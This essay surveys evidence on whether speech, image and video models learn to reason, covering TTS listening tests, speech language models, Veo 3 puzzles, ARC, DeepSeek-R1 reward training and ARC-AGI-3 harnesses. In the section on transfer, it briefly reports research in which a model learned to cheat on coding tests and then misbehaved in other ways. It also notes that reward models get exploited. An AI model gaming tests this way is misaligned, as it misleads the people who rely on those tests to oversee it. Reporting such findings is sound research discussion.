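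Mean opinion scores from different years aren't comparable either. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, explain that listeners tend to use the whole scale, however good or bad the voices are. If every voice in a test is excellent, they give low marks for small flaws. The same score therefore represents better speech as voices improve, so the top of the scale is less of a ceiling than it seems.

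*The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) asked listeners whether each recording was a person or a machine. The developers of one program, StyleTTS2, had reported that listeners preferred its speech to real recordings by 0.28 points, but in this test listeners took it for a person 61% of the time, compared with 78% for the real speaker. Another program, XTTS, got higher quality ratings than professional actors but passed as human only 42% of the time.

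The two commercial programs in the test did much better. When the standard was the actors' expressive, conversational speech, listeners took PlayHT for a person 71.5% of the time, ElevenLabs 69.9% and the actors 70.7%. By 2025, the best programs had reached the perceptual ceiling for short recordings, at least in the two voices tested. This took much longer than the 2017 ratings had suggested.

### Longer passages and the right emphasis

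A listener who hears a sentence on its own can imagine a situation to fit almost any reading of it. The listener can no longer do this once the surrounding sentences make clear what the speaker means.

*Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Clark, Silen and colleagues, 2019) tested a Google program that processed news articles one sentence at a time. Listeners rated real speech slightly higher in whole paragraphs than in separate sentences, but rated synthetic speech lower in paragraphs. The average rating of a paragraph's sentences accounted for only about 9% of the variation in paragraph ratings, so tests on single sentences did not capture most of what listeners responded to in longer passages.

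It isn't certain what the listeners responded to. Clark and colleagues suggest that listeners may rate a passage by its worst moment, and a longer passage has more chances of a bad one. Listeners were also sensitive to contrast, rating a synthetic sentence higher after another synthetic sentence than after real speech.

Later programs take more of the text into account. In *Audiobook-CC* (2025), two existing programs scored 3.72 and 3.88 for whole chapters, while a program that used the surrounding text and instructions about delivery scored 4.25. In *TontaubeV1* (2026), 40 listeners compared two current programs on how well their pauses, emphasis and rhythm fitted the text, and preferred TontaubeV1 in 281 of 400 pairs. If both programs had been indistinguishable from a good human reader, the choices should have split about evenly.

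Reading aloud depends on meaning most clearly in the choice of which words to stress. Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing What to Stress*, use the sentence "The manager booked the flight". The reader should stress "manager" to correct someone who thinks the assistant booked it, and "flight" to correct someone who thinks the manager booked a hotel. Their test contains 113 sentences, each with two contexts that require different emphasis. To get a pair right, a program has to stress the correct word and leave the other unstressed in both contexts.

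Even when the researchers supplied the context, no speech program got more than 3.5% of the pairs right. Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which only had to name the word in writing, got 76.1%. Three smaller language models got 5.3%, 24.8% and 37.2%, in order of size.

The speech programs may be better than their scores suggest. Even when told which word to stress, two of them got only about 11% of the pairs right, so much of the difficulty was in producing the emphasis or detecting it. The program that detected the emphasis agreed only moderately with human listeners, who didn't agree much with one another either. The language models' results are more informative about the task. Choosing the right word requires inferring it from the context, and the larger models were better at this. A small part of reading aloud therefore rewards reasoning, and tests on isolated sentences leave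 that part out.

The difference between people and machines returns in conversation, and it is even larger. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. Nearly 400 people then listened and guessed whether one of the speakers was a machine. They judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for people speaking English and 70% for people speaking Chinese. The researchers collected these judgements by September 2025, so newer systems may do better.

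The ceiling also depends on the listener. People with the most experience of AI guessed correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those with the least. As more people get used to synthetic voices, a voice that passes as human today may stop passing.

However, the systems in Li and colleagues' experiment came close to the human level in logic and in memory of the conversation. They failed because of their rhythm, emphasis and emotion, and because they behaved like assistants. The conversations were short, so longer or harder ones might have given a different result. But the experiment shows that a task can have a lot of room for improvement without most of it requiring reasoning.

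### A small gain in predicting text

Text prediction doesn't need human listeners or labellers to supply the right answer, because the right answer is whatever text came next. Human ability therefore doesn't limit how accurate the predictions can get, but there is still a limit, because nobody can predict details such as a stranger's phone number.

Near that limit, a very small gain can reflect a large change in what a network can do. Suppose that 5 out of every 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) depend on an inference, as the culprit's name does in Sutskever's detective novel. A network learns to make these inferences, which raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9, and nothing else changes. With natural logarithms, which measure loss in *nats* rather than bits, the average loss falls by:

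$$\frac{5}{1000}\times(\ln 0.9-\ln 0.1)=0.005\times 2.197\approx 0.011\ \text{nats}$$

GPT-3's loss was 1.73 nats, so this is a reduction of about 0.6%. It would be almost invisible on a chart, even though the network has gone from usually missing the inference to usually getting it right.

The calculation doesn't show that late gains are improvements in reasoning. The loss would fall by the same amount if the network gave every token a 1.1% higher probability, perhaps because it had learned a little more about punctuation and common phrases. A flattening loss curve is compatible with either kind of improvement.

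In speech recognition, 5 words in 1,000 would be 107 of Switchboard's 21,400 words. Getting all of them wrong would add half a percentage point to the error rate. Correcting the references and the scoring changed the rate by four times as much.

A network doesn't necessarily learn from the people who judge it. Tacotron 2 learned by reproducing the sound of recordings as exactly as possible, without using anyone's ratings, so its training could keep rewarding improvements in accuracy that no listener would notice. The perceptual ceiling mainly limits what researchers can measure and what customers will pay for. But past that ceiling, most of what remains to be learned is probably fine detail of the sound, with only an occasional word whose emphasis depends on an argument made two pages earlier.

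### Widening the task

When listeners can no longer hear a difference, researchers often ask them about something else. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) divides speech quality into ten dimensions, including intonation and whether the speaker slows down for difficult material. In *PromptTTSD* (2026), listeners read a dialogue and rate from 1 to 5 how well the delivery of one line fits it. In image generation, according to the AI Index, faces were so good by 2018 that people found it hard to judge further progress, and researchers moved on to a wider range of subjects.

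Widening the task removes the ceiling, at least until programs catch up. The most believable ceiling is therefore on a narrow task, reading isolated sentences aloud, where the best programs probably have little left to learn that anyone would notice. Image labelling and speech recognition never had a ceiling at the human level. They seemed to have one because percentage scores can't exceed 100 and because some of the labels were wrong until people corrected them.

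A wider task leaves more room for improvement, but whether reasoning helps with that improvement depends on what the task adds. A speech program that has to learn twenty accents and the sound of breathing has plenty to improve, but none of it involves drawing conclusions. Generating video is more promising than labelling because it can require keeping track of hidden objects. If someone puts a cup behind a box and then lifts the box, the cup should still be there. If it has vanished, a viewer can notice the mistake even when each frame looks fine on its own. Keeping track of the cup is a modest kind of inference, and whether video models get from there to reasoning is a separate question.

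Conversation adds the greatest need for reasoning because people can bring up anything, as in the Turing test. But a developer can get that reasoning from a language model and use the speech network only to pronounce the answer. The emphasis test suggests a similar split, with a language model choosing which word to stress and a speech program stressing it. Such a system may do the reasoning that the wider task requires, but that reasoning didn't come from learning to speak.

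## Do models of sound, images and video learn to reason?

A voice assistant that gets its reasoning from a language model can't show whether a network could learn to reason from sound. To find out, researchers would have to train a network on sound, images or video without any text, then give it problems that require reasoning. Few studies have done exactly this. Most studies have involved some text, so it matters where the text was used and how much of the result it could explain.

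The training tasks were also mostly broader than those the doubters of 2017 and 2018 had in mind. Predicting what a speaker will say next, or what a scene will look like five seconds later, requires more inference than transcribing speech or labelling a photograph. Networks that can't learn to reason from these broader tasks are unlikely to learn it from transcription and labelling. The doubters may still be right about those two tasks even if networks do learn to reason from the broader ones.

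### Learning language from sound alone

Children learn to talk before they can read, which suggests that a network might learn a language from recordings. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, estimated how much computing power this would take. A speech language model works like a text model, but predicts short slices of sound instead of pieces of words. A separate network, also trained on audio, divides a recording into 25 slices per second and labels each slice as one of 500 sounds. The language model then learns to predict the next label.

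Cuervo and Marxer trained more than 50 such models, with between 20 million and 823 million weights, on 160,000 hours of English speech. Text entered the training indirectly, because 72,000 of those hours were a computer voice reading very short stories that other researchers had created to teach common sense to text models. The rest came from sources such as audiobooks and talks.

Each test gave the model two recordings, and the model had to assign the higher probability to the right one. The grammar test paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. Story Cloze used four sentences of an everyday story and two possible endings. For example, if a man leaves his umbrella on the train and it starts to rain, the right ending is that he gets wet. Topic Cloze took the wrong ending from a different story, so the model could choose correctly just by matching the ending to the story's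 subject.

| | Grammar | Topic Cloze | Story Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best speech-only model | 61.3% | 78.0% | 56.7% |
| Pythia, a text model | 80.0% | 97.5% | 76.2% |
| People | not tested | 90.2% | 79.9% |

The speech model could usually tell what a story was about, but it was only slightly better than guessing when the ending depended on common sense. Pythia had about eight times as many weights, so Cuervo and Marxer also compared how quickly the two kinds of model improve. They found that a score *Q* grows with computing power *C* roughly as:

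$$Q\propto C^{\gamma}$$

On Story Cloze, γ is 0.046 for text and 0.017 for speech, so ten times as much computing power multiplies a text model's score by 1.11 and a speech model's by 1.04. Two models that both start at 55% would reach about 61% and 57%. To match the text model's gain, the speech model would need about 500 times as much computing power. For grammar it would need about 1,400 times as much, which is why Cuervo and Marxer write that speech models improve up to three orders of magnitude more slowly. The gap widens with scale, and matching the gain from a hundredfold increase for text on Story Cloze would take a 250,000-fold increase for speech.

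Cuervo and Marxer think these estimates are optimistic, because scores level off as they approach their maximum. They suspect that speech models learn slowly partly because the models can take in only about a dozen sentences at a time, while the plot of an audiobook extends over many pages. Models trained on the short spoken stories did better than models trained on the same amount of audiobooks, which fits this explanation. But when the researchers merged common sequences of units to fit more speech into the same space, Story Cloze scores no longer improved with computing power, which the researchers could not explain.

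The recordings also contain much less language than a text model trains on. At 150 words a minute, 160,000 hours of speech is about 1.4 billion words, close to Sutskever's estimate of what a person hears in a lifetime. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens. A billion words is enough for a person, but a person can also look around, handle things and ask questions.

Speech models that start as text models can still do poorly on Story Cloze. One with 13 billion weights, trained further on speech, scored only 55.4%. Another, trained further on both speech and text, scored 61.0%, the highest of the speech systems that Cuervo and Marxer list.

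These results show that learning from speech alone is slow, but it could still lead to reasoning. A recording of a lecture contains the same arguments as its transcript, so a large enough speech model might learn to reason from recordings. That would show that text isn't necessary, but the model would still have learned from reasoning that people had put into words. We still wouldn't know whether a network can learn to reason from sound that contains no language.

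### Asking the same questions aloud

Current voice models can answer difficult questions, though. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) introduced a test made of spoken versions of questions from Big Bench Hard, a written reasoning test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech-to-Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 1,000 recordings in 23 synthetic voices, with 250 recordings for each of four kinds of question. In one kind, the model has to judge whether an argument is valid, and the argument might be "All bakers get up early. Tom gets up early. So Tom is a baker." The voice model answers aloud, and another model compares its answer with the official one.

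OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.6% in May 2026, according to an Artificial Analysis post listed by the aggregator backlist. An unofficial leaderboard, Wizwand's *Complex Multi-step Logical Reasoning on Big Bench Audio*, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 99.4%, Step-Audio-R1.5 at 98.3% and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus at 73.0%. Small differences on the leaderboard mean little, because the developers may not have tested their models the same way.

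A model that gets 96.6% of the spoken questions right could gain at most 3.4 points by reading them instead, so the best voice models lose little by listening on this test. Qwen may have scored lower because it misheard some questions, or because it reasons less well whether questions are spoken or written. Its score on the written versions would help distinguish these explanations.

According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, GPT-Realtime-2 handles the sound, the reasoning and the spoken answer in one process, without first turning the question into text. This doesn't show that the model learned to reason from sound. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training data, but the model also accepts text, so its training almost certainly included text. The test also doesn't require anything specific to sound, such as recognizing sarcasm from a speaker's tone.

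Reasoning is no longer the main weakness of these models. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced an index that gives equal weight to Big Bench Audio, a test of conversational timing and a test of carrying out tasks by voice. GPT-Realtime-2 came first with 77.2%. If its 96.6% on Big Bench Audio was for the same version, it averaged only about 67.5% on the other two tests. This fits what Li and colleagues found in their recorded conversations.

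### Solving puzzles by generating a video

Video contains much more information than speech about how objects move and what people do with them. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether Google's video generator Veo 3 could solve problems without special training for them ("zero-shot"). They gave it a picture and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video starting from the picture. They compare the gradual change from frame to frame to the steps a language model writes out when solving a problem.

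In one test, a red circle had to slide through a maze to a green circle without crossing a wall. A program checked the path frame by frame. In mazes of five cells by five, Veo 3 succeeded in 78%, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. A maze counted as solved if at least one of ten videos was correct, which makes a large difference. If all the mazes were equally hard, a success rate of only 14% per video would be enough:

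$$1-(1-0.14)^{10}\approx 0.78$$

Google's image editor Nano Banana, which draws the whole route in a single picture, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes, so step-by-step movement isn't necessary for those. But Nano Banana failed on all the irregularly shaped mazes, where Veo 3 sometimes succeeded.

In another test, Veo 3 had to mirror a coloured pattern from the left half of a grid onto the right half, with every cell correct. Its success depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. It completed 68% of the random patterns when told to reflect the pattern instantly along the central axis, but 8% when told that it was a master symmetry solver and should mirror the pattern, although the second instruction stated the goal just as clearly. Wiedemer and colleagues reasonably conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what the model can do, but a person who understood mirror images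 would hardly depend so much on the phrasing.

In the analogy test, the model saw an object before and after a change and had to make the same change to another object. Veo 3 could do this for colour and size. For reflections and rotations, it did worse than random guessing among three answers. It usually flipped or turned the object, but along the wrong axis. Because the mistake was systematic, taking the most common answer from ten videos made the results worse.

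Wiedemer and colleagues also made twelve videos for each of 62 other tasks. The system completed a small Sudoku in eight of the twelve, but solved a puzzle modelled on ARC in only one. In another task, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person retrieved it with a tool in eleven videos, but in ten of those something passed through the glass. A video can therefore look like a sensible solution even when it ignores the obstacle that made the task a problem.

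Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* that video models are not yet ready. They collected 59 tasks of 12 kinds, including geometry, counting and reading charts, and made six videos per task with each model. OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average score, 1.72 out of 4, and Veo 3 scored 1.45.

These averages are a poor measure of reasoning. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated each video for five qualities, including smoothness and a stable picture, but gave no separate score for whether the answer was right. Sora 2 scored 2.32 for stability and 0.59 for following the instruction. A video with the wrong answer could therefore score higher than one with the right answer because its picture was steadier.

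When Guo and colleagues inspected Veo 3's videos, they found that the model could sometimes trace a short path with few branches but nearly always failed on long routes with many. When it had to rotate a flat shape, it often rotated the whole scene in three dimensions. In an object-handling task, it produced a new cucumber instead of using the intended one. They conclude that the model relies more on familiar patterns than on general principles.

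The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues count any success as a sign of ability, while Guo and colleagues require reliable success. Reliability matters for reasoning because errors accumulate. A model that gets each turn in a maze right 90% of the time will get through ten turns only 35% of the time. Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Veo improved at mazes in about half a year, so these failures may not last.

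### Captions and rewritten prompts

Veo 3's successes don't show that video alone teaches reasoning, because text entered the system in at least two ways. The model can follow written instructions, so its training must have connected videos with words, most likely through captions. A caption can name what is in a scene and also explain it. From "A boy tries three keys before the door opens", the network can learn what the boy wants and why he keeps trying. Without the caption, it would have to infer this from his movements.

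The video generator also received text when the researchers used it. Google's software first passes each instruction to a language model, which rewrites it for the generator. If the language model can see a Sudoku, it can work out the missing numbers and add to the instruction that, for example, a 4 should appear in the last cell of the second row. The generator then only has to draw the digit. Wiedemer and colleagues think the Sudoku solutions probably came from the language model, and they treat the two models as a single system.

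The researchers tested whether the language model that rewrites Veo 3's prompts could explain their other results. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro pictures of the mazes, the mirror patterns and a robot-navigation task, and it could not solve them reliably. It did much better on mazes typed out in characters, and beat Veo 3 on small ones, but the rewriter would have had to work from the picture. It is therefore unlikely that a language model supplied whole routes through the mazes.

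But a rewriter can help without solving the problem, by turning a vague request into a precise one. Results with the best and worst wordings for random mirror patterns differed by 64 percentage points. The check also doesn't measure the effect of captions. To do that, researchers would have to train two video models on the same footage, one with full captions and one with only object names, and test both without a rewriter.

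### ARC puzzles as pictures

One image model learned to infer rules without any text. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treats each ARC puzzle as a picture that a network must turn into another picture. The network, VARC, has only 18 million weights and uses a standard design for image recognition. It started from random weights and trained only on ARC puzzles.

Training had two stages. In the first, the network trained on 400 public puzzles, plus about 1,000 computer-generated examples of each. In the second, it trained further on the two to four worked examples of a new puzzle. The researchers also flipped and rotated these examples and swapped their colours to create more training data. The second stage took about 70 seconds per puzzle. The network then produced answers for 510 shifted or resized versions of the test grid, and its two most common answers counted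 as its attempts.

VARC solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A combination of two kinds of vision network solved 60.4%, close to the 60.2% reported for the average person. Hu and colleagues list GPT-5 at 44.0%, but a system built on the language model Grok 4 was already ahead when their paper came out, at 79.6%. On ARC-AGI-2, VARC scored 8.3% and the combination 11.1%.

The designers supplied some of the knowledge the network used. Design choices that suit pictures added 27.7 points. These choices in effect built in the assumptions that nearby cells often belong together and that a shape remains the same shape when it moves or gets bigger. The flips and colour swaps rely on the designers' knowledge that most ARC rules still hold after such changes. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, all of this counts as prior knowledge, and the training puzzles count as experience.

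VARC's training on 400 ARC puzzles is the main reason not to take its score as a sign of general reasoning. The test puzzles have new rules, but practice on the training puzzles still helps because both sets share a format and many ideas, such as symmetry, falling objects and lines that extend until they hit something. Without the training puzzles, VARC's score fell to 26.4%. It also lost most of its ability when the puzzles combined several rules, as in ARC-AGI-2.

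The 26.4% result is still striking because the network had no training before it saw the puzzle's few examples. It also counts against the strongest version of the method claim, because a network that learns by small adjustments to its weights can work out some unfamiliar rules without built-in symbols for reasoning or any training on text.

It doesn't count against the task claim about labelling photographs, because ARC tasks consist almost entirely of finding the rule. ARC grids are also pictures only in a limited sense. They have ten exact colours and no shadows, blur or hidden objects, so they are more like the Othello boards described earlier than like photographs or video.

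### From text to other kinds of data, and from images

Text training can help with data that isn't text. A text model compresses photographs well, but that finding doesn't show whether text is better for this than other training. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison on other tasks in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*. They took GPT-2, froze the layers that do nearly all of its computation, and trained only about 0.09% of the weights, mainly those that feed in new data and read out an answer. They did the same with networks trained on other data and with untrained networks.

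The tasks included recalling strings of bits, recognising objects in small photographs, predicting how a protein folds and calculating with nested lists. One such calculation is to take the smaller of 2 and 3, then find the largest of that number and 4, 3, 1 and 0, which gives 4.

| Training before freezing | Bit strings | Lists | Photographs | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 75.8% | 34.3% | 61.7% | 9.3% |
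| Recalling bit strings | 100% | 35.4% | 62.6% | 7.8% |
| Labelling photographs | 100% | 37.4% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| Text | 100% | 38.4% | 68.2% | 12.7% |

The network trained on text did better than one with random weights on all four tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that text training helped with proteins because a protein, like a text, is a sequence of separate units with a kind of grammar. However, the protein task was the only one for which they adjusted the text network's training settings.

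The network trained to label photographs is the closest to a direct test of the doubters' claims from 2017 and 2018. Its frozen layers had learned only labelling, which is an interface-level task, but they did better than random weights at recalling bits and calculating with lists. The strictest version of the transfer claim, that nothing carries over, is therefore false. However, the gain on lists was only about 3 points, and the network got most of the answers wrong. On proteins, it did worse than random weights. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the image network processes its input differently from GPT-2.

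Random weights are enough to reach most of the score on lists and photographs. The network's design evidently contributes much of the performance before any training, and training a small part of the network adds more. "Universal computation" overstates these results, since sorting data into categories mostly doesn't require long chains of reasoning.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) examined what text models know about the visual world before they see any images. It separates the ability to perceive a picture from the ability to reason about what is in it. The reasoning ability came mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing, and it kept growing as models trained on more of them. Text describing how things look was also crucial, but its benefit levelled off quickly. After training on text, a model needed relatively little image data to apply its reasoning to pictures.

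The same explanation is plausible for voice models, which may learn to reason mainly from text and then learn to apply that reasoning to sound. The study doesn't show that reasoning can come only from text, because it varied the text that models learned from and didn't look for reasoning in models that had learned only from images.

### Reasoning without text

None of these studies found a model that could reason across several fields without having trained on text. VARC infers rules, but only for coloured grids. The speech models trained on stories about many kinds of everyday events, yet they did only slightly better than guessing when choosing an ending required common sense. Even these models had learned partly from written stories read aloud. The voice and video systems that handled many kinds of problems had all learned from text or captions.

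This gives the doubters' conclusion about speech and vision only limited support, because nobody in these studies trained a text-free model at anything near the scale of a leading language model. Cuervo and Marxer's largest had 823 million weights, fewer than GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Developers who want a useful product also have little reason to leave text out. The lack of results may therefore reflect developers' spending choices as much as the limits of what sound and video can teach.

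The most interesting case would be a network trained on many years of video with the captions, speech and visible writing removed. Researchers could explain each test problem with examples instead of instructions, such as two solved mazes before an unsolved one, or several machines being repaired before a broken one. If the network got better at such problems in many fields as it grew, it would have learned to reason without copying anyone's written or spoken reasoning. It would still have watched people solve problems, so researchers would also need to test it on problems that nobody in the footage had solved.

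## What was added to text prediction, and how much it matters

Voice and video systems got much of their reasoning from language models, which no longer get all of theirs from predicting text. Developers now also train language models with rewards, let them reason at length in writing before they answer, and connect them to tools and stored notes. The result could be one general predictor with a few minor additions, or an architecture whose parts each do something the predictor can't. The best evidence comes from removing one addition at a time and testing what the system can still do.

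### Training on answers that a program can check

The biggest change to training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek describe how they did this. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion weights that had so far learned only to predict text. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and repeated these steps:

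1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its working.
2. A program checks the answers. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
3. Correct answers earn a reward, and so does using the required format. Nobody marks the working.
4. The training program compares each answer's reward with the rewards for the whole group, and makes the better answers more likely.

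The comparison in the last step uses this formula:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here *r* is an answer's reward, "std" is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *A* determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. Then *A* is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one answer is right, its *A* is +3.87, so training encourages rare successes most strongly. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

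The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, up from 15.6% before this training. The training included no examples of good working, but the model's working grew longer, and it began to check its steps and try other approaches. At one stage it suddenly started writing "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step.

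Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 15.6% to 77.9%, so it was a substantial addition. But the model could already solve some of the problems, and its pretraining had included a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek's researchers think this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the final model, R1, the researchers added fine-tuning on readable examples and more reinforcement learning. In this reinforcement learning, programs still checked answers to reasoning problems, and other models scored answers to general questions for helpfulness and safety.

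| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Following instructions exactly | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Comparisons of chat answers (AlpacaEval) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1 was far more useful in conversation than R1-Zero and clearly better at programming, but it scored about the same or lower in mathematics and science. In those two subjects, text prediction and rewards for correct answers were enough to reach R1's level.

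The method works less well when no program can check the answer, as with a short story. If another model scores the answers, the model being trained learns to exploit the scoring model's weaknesses. The researchers therefore used these scores as rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps.

### Whether training on mathematics helps elsewhere

General reasoning has to work in many fields, so a gain in mathematics alone would not be enough. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields.

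To find out why, they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The table gives the average score on four tests of each kind.

| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
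| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

The two copies improved by similar amounts in mathematics, but imitation made the model worse at much of what it could do before, such as answering questions in a conversation. Reinforcement learning changed the model less. On mathematics problems it mainly changed how likely the model was to use words such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, while imitation pushes it towards another model's way of writing.

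Reinforcement learning did transfer to other reasoning, but the average gain of 21 points overstates how much. About two thirds of that gain comes from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, and imitation raised that score just as much. A model that has only predicted text may do badly on such a test because it doesn't give its answer in a usable form, and almost any training on questions and answers would help with that. On the other three tests, which cover science, programming and medicine, reinforcement learning added about 10 points on average.

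*Play to Generalize* (2025) reports transfer from a task that looks even less promising, playing simple arcade games such as Snake. After training on the games, a model that handles images and text got better at mathematics questions with pictures, although the games contained no equations. This is further evidence against the strict transfer claim. However, unlike a network trained only on Snake, the model had already learned from a large amount of text, so the games may have taught it to use that knowledge more carefully.

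Unwanted habits can transfer too. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic fine-tuned a model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with rewards on coding tasks. It learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to. Further training made it behave well in chat-like tests but not when it worked on code. So what a model learns from rewards sometimes spreads widely and sometimes stays within one kind of task.

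### New ability or better use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. One way to test this is to give the original model many attempts, which can raise its score a great deal, as the calculation for Veo 3's mazes showed. If all problems were equally hard, DeepSeek's starting score of 15.6% would imply a 93% chance of success within 16 attempts, and the trained model's 77.9% on a single attempt would look less like a new ability. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared several models this way. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the original models overtook them with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made existing solutions more likely and had even narrowed the range of problems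 a model could solve.

Results from very large numbers of attempts can be misleading, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that makes 1,000 random guesses has a 63% chance of hitting the right one. Researchers therefore need to check the working as well, as Yue and colleagues did for some of the hardest problems. A right answer among 1,000 attempts is also of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is.

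There is also no sharp line between the two views. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete the proof 35% of the time. The original model could already do every step, but it almost never completed the proof. Once the model succeeds more often, reinforcement learning can reward the whole proof and build on it to train the model on harder ones.

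The dispute matters for the claim that predicting text is enough for general reasoning. If Yue and colleagues are right, models learn to reason during pretraining, and training by reward makes that reasoning more reliable. But if training by reward can keep expanding the range of problems a model can solve, text prediction only has to provide a starting point.

### A language model and a proof checker

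DeepSeek uses its checking program only during training, but other systems keep using a checker afterward. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, joins a language model to Lean, the proof-checking language described earlier. The language model suggests a step, and Lean either rejects it or accepts it and reports what remains to be proved. A search program keeps track of the accepted steps, continues from the most promising ones and backs out of dead ends. Each finished proof also becomes training material for the language model.

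The search depends on good suggestions. If a ten-step proof has 50 options at each step, there are nearly 10¹⁷ sequences to try. If the language model can narrow each choice to three, only 59,049 remain. The model also depends on Lean, because a fluent proof with one false step looks much like a sound one. Without Lean's checks, errors would go unnoticed and there would be no reliable reward signal for training.

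At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry performed at silver-medal level, after people translated the problems into formal language. Like AlphaGo, this is a composite system, and it looks like the cooperation between different processes that Goertzel wanted. But it is limited to mathematics, and no comparable program can check whether a business plan is sound or a diagnosis is right.

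### The same model with a better memory

A *harness* is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. ARC-AGI-3 games can take hundreds of moves, so the harness has to determine what information is still available to the model when it chooses the next one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) compares two harnesses running the same model.

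With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. In the table, "effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before each answer.

| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
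|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Better memory raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness with reasoning switched off than in the first at maximum effort. The best run with the second harness also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

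In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off works out its moves in the visible notes, which the harness keeps, whereas hidden reasoning is lost after each move.

The harness contains no rules, maps or search for good moves, so the comparison doesn't show that it solved the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two features with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so tripling that would give about 23%, far below Astra's score without the extra features. Good memory helps a great deal when the model has worked out something useful to remember. News reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% attributed the whole difference to the model, although the harness was also different.

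It isn't clear which harness is fairer. People playing these games remember why they made their last move, so the Provider Adapter harness seems closer to how they play. But ARC Prize expects a future AGI to succeed with notes alone, and it uses the Standard harness to compare companies.

Astra's notes, which suggest how it played, use a shorthand it invented for the objects in a game and the order of its planned actions, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a path, then one for combat, one for moving patrols and one to check its predictions against the screen. Much like the modules of a cognitive architecture, each program had its own job, but Astra wrote them during the game and no designer had planned them.

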